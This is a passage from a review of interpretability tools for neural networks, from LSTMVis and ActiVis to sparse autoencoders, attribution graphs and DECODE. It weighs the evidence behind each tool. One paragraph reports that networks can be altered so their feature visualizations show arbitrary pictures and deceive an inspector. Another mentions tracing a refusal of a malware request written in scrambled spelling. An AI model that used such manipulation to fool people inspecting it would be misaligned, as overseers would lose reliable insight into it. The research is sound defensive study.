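where c numbers the hidden states. It ranks passages by how many states S₁ and S₂ share. If the user's phrase switches on states 3, 8 and 20, a passage with states 3, 8, 20 and 41 ranks above one with only 3 and 8. Among passages with equal overlap, those with fewer additional states come first. The 50 best matches appear in rows, and the user can colour the words by grammatical category or another known property to see what the matches have in common.

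Strobelt and colleagues first tried this search on an artificial language of nested parentheses, with digits showing the nesting depth. They selected a passage at the fourth level, and the matches suggested that several hidden states tracked that level. The correct depth is known at every position, so the language is a good test of whether the search can find a real pattern.

They then examined a language model with two layers of 650 hidden states, trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, although their first words differed. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. This suggested that the model distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, even though it was trained only to predict the next word.

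To test the idea outside the tool, Strobelt and colleagues computed S₁ for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection and projected the results with PCA, which separated the two kinds clearly. The test covers many more phrases than the 50 matches, so its result is less likely to depend on a lucky choice of example. But some of the separation may come from the words themselves, since the network's input vectors for nouns and verbs may already differ. As with the digit plots of hidden layers, a comparison with the raw inputs and an untrained network would help. Showing that the model uses these states for its predictions would require changing them and observing the output.

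Single hidden states were seldom meaningful in text, except those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They were clearer in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one state switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when the progression resolved. Searching by groups of states is therefore more widely useful than searching for one unit per concept.

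A genomics researcher used the tool to check a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. The researcher found that one layer was using very few of its available states and that another showed the effects of a badly aligned convolutional layer. Strobelt and colleagues report that these findings informed later experiments but do not give the results of those experiments.

About 5,600 people visited the LSTMVis website in its first week. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of them used only the datasets from the introductory video. The display becomes hard to read as a whole above about 500 hidden states, and a single layer of the newspaper model has more than that.

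### ActiVis

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed *ActiVis* with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. The tool is for engineers at large companies, who often have sets of test cases whose correct answers they know. An early version showed the activations for one example at a time, so users could not compare examples. A second version showed every layer at once, which overwhelmed users. In the final version, the user selects a layer from a diagram of the model and then sees a matrix for that layer alone.

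Each column of the matrix is a unit. Each row is either a single example or a subset that the user defines, such as all questions containing "where", and darker cells stand for stronger activation. For a subset, the cell shows the average

(1/|S|) Σᵢ aᵢᵤ,

where aᵢᵤ is the activation of unit u for example i and the sum runs over the examples in S. Computing these averages takes about as long as testing the model, so the method can handle very large datasets. Developers have to add only three function calls to a model's code, and Facebook made the tool available on its internal machine learning platform.

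These averages can hide differences between examples, as an averaged partial dependence curve can. Some Facebook researchers raised a similar concern about summary statistics, and Kahng and colleagues added a t-SNE plot of the individual examples next to the matrix.

The ActiVis paper demonstrates the tool with an invented user who examines a network that sorts questions into six categories. The network misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", like "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user creates a subset of all "What is" questions, finds no clear pattern in its row of neuron activations and concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the questions' purposes.

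That conclusion does not follow from the row alone. "What is" questions belong to several categories, so their average activations would look mixed even if the network classified every one correctly. A better test would use separate rows for "What is" questions about numbers and about descriptions. If the two rows looked alike, the suspicion would have more support. The user then trains models that consider longer sequences of words, but the demonstration does not include their accuracy.

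Three Facebook employees from outside the design team also explored their own text classifiers in one-hour sessions. One noticed that some units never became active and that texts with very different content produced similar activations, and decided to change the training settings. Another found words that activated the network less than expected. Kahng and colleagues do not report whether the models improved.

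### Summit

ActiVis doesn't show how units in one layer affect the next, and CNNVis shows connections without singling out those that matter for a particular class. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws a graph for each class, showing which connections between layers matter for it. The nodes are channels, which researchers often treat as single units. A channel is one pattern detector in a convolutional layer, together with its activations at every position in the image. The tool was applied to InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

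The program first counts how often each channel is among the most strongly activated for photographs of a given class. For each photograph, it divides every channel's highest activation by the layer's total, then records channels from strongest to weakest until they account for 3% of that total. It then adds up these records over all photographs of the class.

Next, the program counts the influences between channels. A channel's activation is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the previous layer. For each contribution, the program takes the highest value anywhere in the picture, and it records the five largest of these. Adding up these records over all the pictures in the class gives each connection a weight.

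Finally, it applies Personalized PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network. The method can be pictured as a walker who follows connections, favoring those with large weights, and occasionally jumps to a channel that is often active for the class. The channels where the walker spends the most time score highest and appear in the graph, which Hohman and colleagues call an attribution graph. Researchers now also use this name for graphs that trace how a language model produces an answer, but those are computed differently.

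The tool shows each channel as a synthetic image of the pattern that activates it. When the user points at a channel, it also shows ten real image patches and highlights the channel's connections.

The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for a fish's eye, face or fins. The first detectors of fish bodies and scales appeared in a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. They compared the tench with the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. The lionfish graph had no detectors for people and many for stripes and quills.

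The photographs explain why the hand detectors are active, but activity does not prove that the classifier needs them. For example, Summit also showed five channels with high activations for pictures of any kind, including one that responded to the frame of the image. These channels appeared to be important for many classes, so Hohman and colleagues removed them and recomputed all the graphs. Researchers could test whether the tench classifier relies on hands by covering them in the photographs, as the hair study did with hair, and measuring the change in accuracy. The graph also leaves out connections that suppress a channel, because the program records only the largest contributions.

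All the published findings on Summit come from its makers. They presented it to researchers in industry and government, and planned long-term studies of people using it on their own models.

### Teaching tools

Tools for students can avoid the problem of too many units by using a very small network. CNN Explainer runs a small image classifier with ten classes in a web browser and displays the output of every channel. When the user clicks on a channel, the tool shows the calculation step by step, as a small window slides across the picture, multiplies the values under it by weights and adds them up.

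GAN Lab explains generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Its examples are points on a plane instead of pictures, so learners can watch the synthetic points move towards the real ones during training, without distortion from a projection. But GAN Lab doesn't show learners the difficulties that come with large networks and high-dimensional data.

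Students in a small study of CNN Explainer enjoyed using it and felt it helped them understand the network. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they learned more than they would have from a lecture or textbook. The GAN Lab paper illustrates the tool's use with scenarios, which are weaker evidence of learning.

### Synthetic images of what excites a unit

The synthetic images in Summit come from feature visualization, also known as activation maximization. Here "feature" means the pattern a unit responds to. The program starts with random noise and looks for the image x that maximises

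a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation. R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets its strength. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in every pixel would affect this value and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The network's weights stay fixed.

Without a penalty, the result tends to look like noise. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also describes blurring the image slightly at each step. Such choices make the pictures easier to recognise, but part of what the viewer sees then comes from the penalty and not from the unit.

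CNNVis's real image patches are simpler to obtain and have no such penalty, but synthesis can help separate features that occur together in real pictures. If the patches that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs' faces, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that a dataset may not contain the pattern that most strongly activates a unit, and that several strong examples do not always show clearly what the unit responds to. The paper also extends synthesis to the hidden layers of vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

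### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this advantage directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants reference images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and others that excited it very little. Participants then chose which of two new photographs they thought would excite the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

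In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with the same arrangement, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. Showing only one strongly exciting image lowered accuracy to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and results were only slightly better for channels that looked especially easy to interpret than for random ones.

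Testing on photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images, but Borowski and colleagues argue that it is the right test because users want to understand how a network handles natural pictures. Their task was also unusually easy, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's response. The 82% is therefore close to the best that synthetic images could achieve, and they would probably do worse in ordinary use.

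The experiment did not settle whether synthetic images better distinguish possible causes of a unit's activation, such as a dog's eye and its face. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, one with a square covering the area where it reduced the activation most and one where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one type of reference image.

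People who saw no references were right about 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a picture is often the more harmful change. Synthetic references raised this to about 67%. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%. Synthetic images therefore helped somewhat, but had no clear advantage over photographs on the task that should have suited them best. The two lead authors also took the test and scored in a similar range, so lack of effort among the online participants is unlikely to explain the results.

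### When the images mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their feature visualizations showed arbitrary pictures while their behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. Whoever supplies a model could therefore deceive an inspector who relies on these visualizations alone.

Most developers examine their own networks and have no reason to fear this. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. For each layer, they measured the similarity of activations and rescaled it as

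(v − d) / (s − d),

where v compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, s compares photographs within a class and d compares photographs from different classes. A value of 1 means that the synthetic image is processed like another photograph of its class, and 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of something else.

The values stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is to be expected, since synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, but the gap extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images. This is compatible with the 82% in the earlier experiment, because a synthetic image can contain useful clues to what a unit prefers even if the network processes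 it differently from natural images.

They also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's minimum and maximum outputs. Suppose two units each have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a single input rises from 0 to 1. One stays near 0 until the input reaches 0.9, while the other is already near 1 when the input is 0.1. They have the same minimum and maximum, yet at an input of 0.5 one outputs nearly 0 and the other nearly 1. For someone who knows only the extremes, the safest guess at that input is 0.5, which is wrong by almost half the range for either unit. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate than this.

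This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave more regularly. Still, it means that a synthetic image is not proof of what a unit does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images alongside real examples to form hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means. They add that real examples can also be manipulated.

### Later methods

One response has been to make synthetic images more like real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that activate the unit, or photographs of the chosen class, and adjusts the synthetic image to produce a similar distribution of activations in earlier layers, rather than the highest possible activation.

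The program compares two distributions of activations by sorting each one and pairing the values by rank. If a channel has activations of 1, 2 and 9 at three positions in a real image and 9, 4 and 8 in the synthetic one, the pairs are 1 and 4, 2 and 8, and 9 and 9. The average squared difference is (9 + 36 + 0) / 3 = 15. An image that repeats a pattern everywhere has too many high activations, so it gets a large penalty. For units in hidden layers, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. This keeps grass out of the synthetic image for a unit that detects beaks, even if most of the birds in the photographs stand on grass.

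Görgün and colleagues report that people found the images easier to understand than those from older methods, and that the method also works on vision transformers. Generating an image takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit. But the method depends on real examples and misses whatever they leave out, which removes part of the original reason for synthesising images. The program also optimises for a natural look, so a more natural image is weak evidence that it describes the unit correctly. A stricter test would be whether people predict activations better with these images than with the real patches used to make them.

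Views of units may also be hard to interpret because of the units themselves. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared image networks in large experiments with human participants. Larger models, larger datasets, and newer architectures and training methods did not make single units easier to interpret. The experiments rest on the assumption that each unit stands for one pattern, but some units respond strongly to several unrelated things, and a network can also represent one pattern by a combination of units. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations in language models.

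## Views inside language models

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models, most tools for these models displayed attention, because its numbers seemed readable as they stood.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers for every token and adds them to the numbers already in that token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's list by a table called the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token that could come next.

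Each layer has two parts. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of ordinary units, processes each token separately. The attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of a query and the sum runs over all the tokens that i has access to. The head passes on the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

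### Attention displays

The attention weights for each token are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to draw. BertViz, released by Jesse Vig in 2019, shows the text in two columns and draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with stronger lines for larger weights. An overview shows all the heads as thumbnails. AttentionViz, from 2023, covers many sentences at once. It plots a head's queries and keys as dots on one plane, so that a query tends to lie near the keys it attends to. It uses projections such as t-SNE and UMAP, which introduce distortions.

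Viewers naturally take a strong line to mean that a word was important for the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace how early displays led to a dispute over this interpretation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights in recurrent networks often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights constructed separately for each example do not amount to a model that anyone could train. When they trained complete models to use different attention, the alternative weights were less informative about the words than the original ones.

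The formula shows how both sides can be partly right. If two tokens have the same value list, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same sum as 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights don't show which token mattered. The lengths of the value lists also matter: a weight of 0.9 on a list of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a list of length 5 contributes 0.5. In a transformer's upper layers, a token's list also contains information from other tokens, so a line to a word may represent information from elsewhere in the sentence. An attention display is therefore good evidence of where a head takes information from, but weak evidence of how much that information affected the output. To measure that effect, researchers have to change or block the head and run the model again.

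### Decoding layers into words

Another approach uses the residual stream. Normally the program applies the unembedding matrix only after the last layer, but the lists have the same length at every layer, so it can apply the matrix earlier too. This is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. With xₗ as a token's list after layer l and W_U as the unembedding matrix, the scores are

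W_U · norm(xₗ),

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling. The display is a table with a row for each layer and a column for each token, and each cell contains the highest-scoring next word. A user can see at which layer the eventual answer first appears and which words preceded it.

Early layers may represent information in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't fit, so nonsense in the early rows doesn't mean that those layers have computed nothing. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate translation for each layer. The words then look more sensible, but some of the improvement may come from the translation. Both lenses also miss information that a layer holds for later use if it doesn't yet favour any particular next word.

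The LM Transparency Tool, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, also shows the routes between layers. It works backwards from the predicted word, keeps only the connections whose contributions exceed a threshold the user sets, and draws them as lines in a diagram of tokens and layers. Clicking on a head or an MLP unit shows the words it promotes. The diagram narrows the search to a few parts of the network, but many of these units respond to several unrelated things.

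### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for combinations of units that have a clearer meaning. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f contains one number per feature, and f is much longer than x. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the tables W_enc and W_dec and the constants b so that x̂ comes close to x while few features are active, for instance by minimising

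‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. If a text about a yellow duck activates a duck feature at 3 and a yellow feature at 2, then x̂ is three times the duck column plus twice the yellow column plus b_dec.

This procedure doesn't name the features, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features. At one minute each, labelling them would take 273 to 4,369 hours, and the upper figure is more than two years of full-time work. Each of a model's many layers can also have its own SAE. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, a method that a team at OpenAI introduced for single units in 2023.

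### Browsing features

Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for every feature in many open SAEs. Each page gives an automatically written label and example texts, with darker highlighting on tokens that activate the feature more strongly. The examples range from strong to weak activation because a feature that looks consistent in its strongest examples can look much less consistent in weaker ones. The page also lists the words that the feature promotes and suppresses, which the site computes by multiplying the unembedding matrix by the feature's direction. For one family of Google's Gemma 2 models, the examples come from 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature for a rare topic may have few good examples.

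Such pages are useful once a user knows which feature to open. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start from a concept. The user types a description, and a text-embedding model compares it with the labels of all features. To suggest a layer, the program counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels belong to each layer's SAE, ranks the layers on each count and averages the ranks. It then plots the chosen layer's features with UMAP and highlights the matches.

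This map positions features by the meanings of their labels, so two features with the same wrong label appear side by side even if they behave differently. To check a label, ConceptViz plots example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how closely they match the label. If texts activate the feature strongly but match the label poorly, the label may leave something out.

In one scenario, an expert searched for "plant" and found feature 983 in the fourth layer, labelled as references to plants. The plot contained a text with high activation and a poor match, in which "plant" meant a factory. The feature was evidently responding to the word as well as to the botanical meaning. The expert then tested the feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes:

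x ← x + strength × W_dec[feature].

The prompt described entering a beautiful garden. Positive steering strengths produced more botanical vocabulary, and negative ones moved the text towards emotions and the surroundings. This supports a causal link that example texts alone can't establish. But a garden prompt already makes plant words likely, so a stronger test would use an unrelated prompt. It would also compare the result with steering by other features at the same strength.

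Another scenario compared two features related to superheroes, 9638 and 6610. Feature 9638 responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it represents characters from entertainment franchises and that 6610 represents heroes in general. The result for 9638 supports the first conclusion, but the second also requires 6610 to respond to Hercules.

Twelve computer science students who tried ConceptViz rated each part above 4 out of 5 on average. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature in the guided task. Nobody did the task with Neuronpedia alone for comparison.

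In SAE Semantic Explorer, by Yan and colleagues, the user loads a list of concepts sorted into categories, and the tool retrieves only the features whose labels match them. One list had 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total, so most features never appear on the screen.

The tool draws a ball mapper graph next to a UMAP plot. To make the graph, the program groups features in their original space, without first projecting them onto a plane, by covering them with balls of a chosen radius. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. One ball held features for sugar, honey and bee, linking the food and animal categories. A larger radius merges groups that a smaller one would separate.

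A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. The model may mix the two meanings of the word, or the labels may mention only one of them. Users cannot tell which from the display because it retrieves features by their labels, a dependence that Yan and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, a concept that seems to be missing from a layer may only be missing from its labels.

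### Attribution graphs

Feature browsers show what activates a feature but not how features work together to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs to show this. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses sparse features to reproduce what an MLP computes from its input, rather than to reconstruct the input itself. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

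For a small 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. For the prompt under study, the program therefore adds the difference back as error terms and reuses the attention weights from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, although the replacement may reach them through different steps.

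The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the strength of the direct connection between them. A source with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input, and a negative edge holds the target back. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

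Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. With A now standing for the table of these shares, the total influence between nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40% of the answer's input, this path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. The user sets how much to keep, as in this example for a prompt that ends in an acronym:

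| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures the share of important nodes' input that comes from nodes the graph explains, counting pruned nodes as errors. Graphs for longer prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. In the viewer, users can follow a path by clicking from node to node, open a feature's example texts, and collect selected nodes in a smaller diagram.

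### What people add and what the graph omits

Researchers do further work by hand to produce the simple diagrams in publications. They read the examples for each feature, write a label, and then group features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues used human labels because they found them more reliable than automatic ones. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three features. Grouping is often necessary because features can be very specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve.

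Researchers group features according to the claim they want to illustrate, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph. The team therefore tests its diagrams by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the result. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. These results are good evidence for the separate paths, but the graph does not predict every digit.

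In these tests, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers with the largest effect, which favours a positive result. A broader test found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

Because the program fixes the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the crucial step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the first "Aunt". An attention display would at least draw a line between the second "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally".

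Error terms cause other gaps. For a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The graph also omits inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about an unfamiliar name, a researcher needs to know why these features are off.

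Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. *Circuit-tracer* computes graphs for open models and lets users test an explanation by changing feature values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reviewed the work in *The circuits research landscape* (2025), by which time users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a small Gemma model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Its graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

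The reviewers add that each attribution graph describes one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show features for particular combinations of digits, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the spiral.

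### Automatic grouping

Fully annotating an attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label the features and group the labels, at a cost of about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the program found a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed such features in two of the remaining graphs, and the third contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, which is good evidence that they matter to the answer.

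The comparison with human work is less convincing. Another language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten labels belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features and 66.6% for human groups. This test suits the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from labels of this kind. The two kinds of group scored almost the same (81.7% and 81.8%) when the task was to recognise texts that activate the group. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

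Other methods give the labelling model more evidence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to extra prompts on the same subject, and *ADAG* (2026) describes groups by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they affect. In all of these methods, language models still write the descriptions and usually grade them too.

### DECODE

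Kim and colleagues built DECODE to bring people back into this process. They applied it to an SAE with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each label every feature. For each feature, users also see 20 example texts, five from each quarter of its activation range.

Each label receives three scores between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. For the detection score, Llama reads the label and judges which texts activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding score measures, without a judge, how often an activating text is closer in meaning to the label than a random text is.

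DECODE also measures how far the labels agree. It splits them into phrases and clusters phrases with similar meanings. If a model's label has p phrases, each phrase has weight 1/p. A cluster's score is

Sₖ = (Eₖ − 1) / 2 × (sum of the weights in the cluster),

where Eₖ is the number of models with a phrase in it. The consensus for the feature is the sum of all Sₖ divided by 3. Suppose each model writes two phrases and all three share one of them. That cluster scores 1 × 1.5, the remaining phrases score 0, and the consensus is 0.5. If only two models share the phrase, the consensus falls to about 0.17.

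The user works in three stages. In the first, the user looks for pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate, so the fault appeared only when an expert read the two features side by side. In the second stage, the user decides whether the labels fit the examples, and in the third, why a label failed. The labelling models may have missed a pattern in the spelling or context, or the feature may have no consistent pattern.

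DECODE users label only some of the 16,384 features by hand, and a support vector machine learns from their labels. At each stage, DECODE first suggests typical cases, then cases where the classifier's predictions are uncertain, and finally cases where two other classifiers make different predictions. Once the predictions stabilise, the user applies them to the remaining features. In the later stages, the classifier's input is 11 numbers per feature that summarise scores, consensus and activation. The input does not include the texts, so the classifier cannot distinguish two faults that produce similar numbers.

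Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the task and made 138, 167 and 168 judgements, respectively. These judgements directly determined the final category of 88, 85 and 106 features. The table gives the totals after the classifier labelled the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary split between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
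| Labels miss a spelling pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No consistent pattern (noisy) | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In all three sessions, most failures were attributed to noisy features. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than rewriting the instructions for the labelling models. The experts' direct judgements support this conclusion: they judged 16, 20 and 25 features to be noisy, and found a missed pattern in 5, 9 and 6. The estimate that nearly half of all features are noisy is less certain, because DECODE chose the hand-labelled features for being typical or difficult, and the classifier assigned more than 99% of the final categories. Checking 100 randomly chosen features by hand would give the share of noisy features to within about 10 percentage points.

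### How accurate the labels were

To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category. One of the authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features separately, and the author then consulted the model's reasons before settling each label. The team used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

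| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert's session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's direct labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's spread labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The labels experts assigned directly were much better than those the classifier spread from them. Combining experts helped mainly because direct labels replaced spread ones. With all three experts, every feature in the reference set had at least one direct label, so the 0.62 does not measure how well the method labels the other 16,000 features. The spread labels may be better on those features, since the reference set contains many difficult cases, but the study reports no figure.

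The automatic baseline identified only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87% across their sessions. The experts did clearly better here, but the baseline was lenient. It accepted any feature with an average score above 0.35, so labels no better than guessing could pass. The baseline found more of the arbitrary splits than the experts did, 77% compared with 23% to 44%.

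### What agreement among models is worth

DECODE treats agreement among the labelling models as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare the judgements of several people who code the same interviews. How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of features have a pattern that the models can describe correctly, and the models agree on 90% of these. If they agree on a wrong label for only 10% of the rest, an agreed label is right with probability

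0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93.

If they share a weakness and agree on a wrong label for 60% of the rest, the probability drops to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 0.69.

The three models in DECODE are likely to make the same mistakes because they all work from examples of what activates the same feature. An expert who saw no pattern for feature 582 adopted the agreed phrase "careful examination of records", then went back to the texts and found several that did not fit. The phrases also affect people's judgement. The expert who read them before the examples later reversed three decisions, while the two who read the examples first did not show this effect.

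The scores are not fully independent evidence either, since Llama produces two of the three and also writes some of the labels. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgements of labels correlated at 0.74 with human judgements, while its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5's. These figures come from separate comparisons, but they fit the concern that models judge more like each other than like people. Model judges are still useful, since GPT-5-mini and the humans agreed in 97.3% of cases. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the labelling and grading procedure, which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

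Some newer studies test feature labels more strictly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies grade each other's labels, and some of the test texts activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled. A label that is too broad, such as "mathematics" for a feature that responds only to calculus, can easily pass a test against random texts but should fail this one. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a program labels both what triggers a feature and what the feature causes, and the human raters do not see the model judge's verdict. DECODE's reference labels lack this safeguard. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid shared example texts by training a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction.

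People who work only from examples make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's researchers first labelled one arithmetic feature "the sum ends in 5" because that was true of the examples they read. When they tested it on all sums of two numbers below 100, it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. One of DECODE's experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature activates, which ConceptViz already offers. Typing in 17 + 18 would have exposed the wrong label, because the sum ends in 5 but the feature stays off.

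## Following the runs of AI agents

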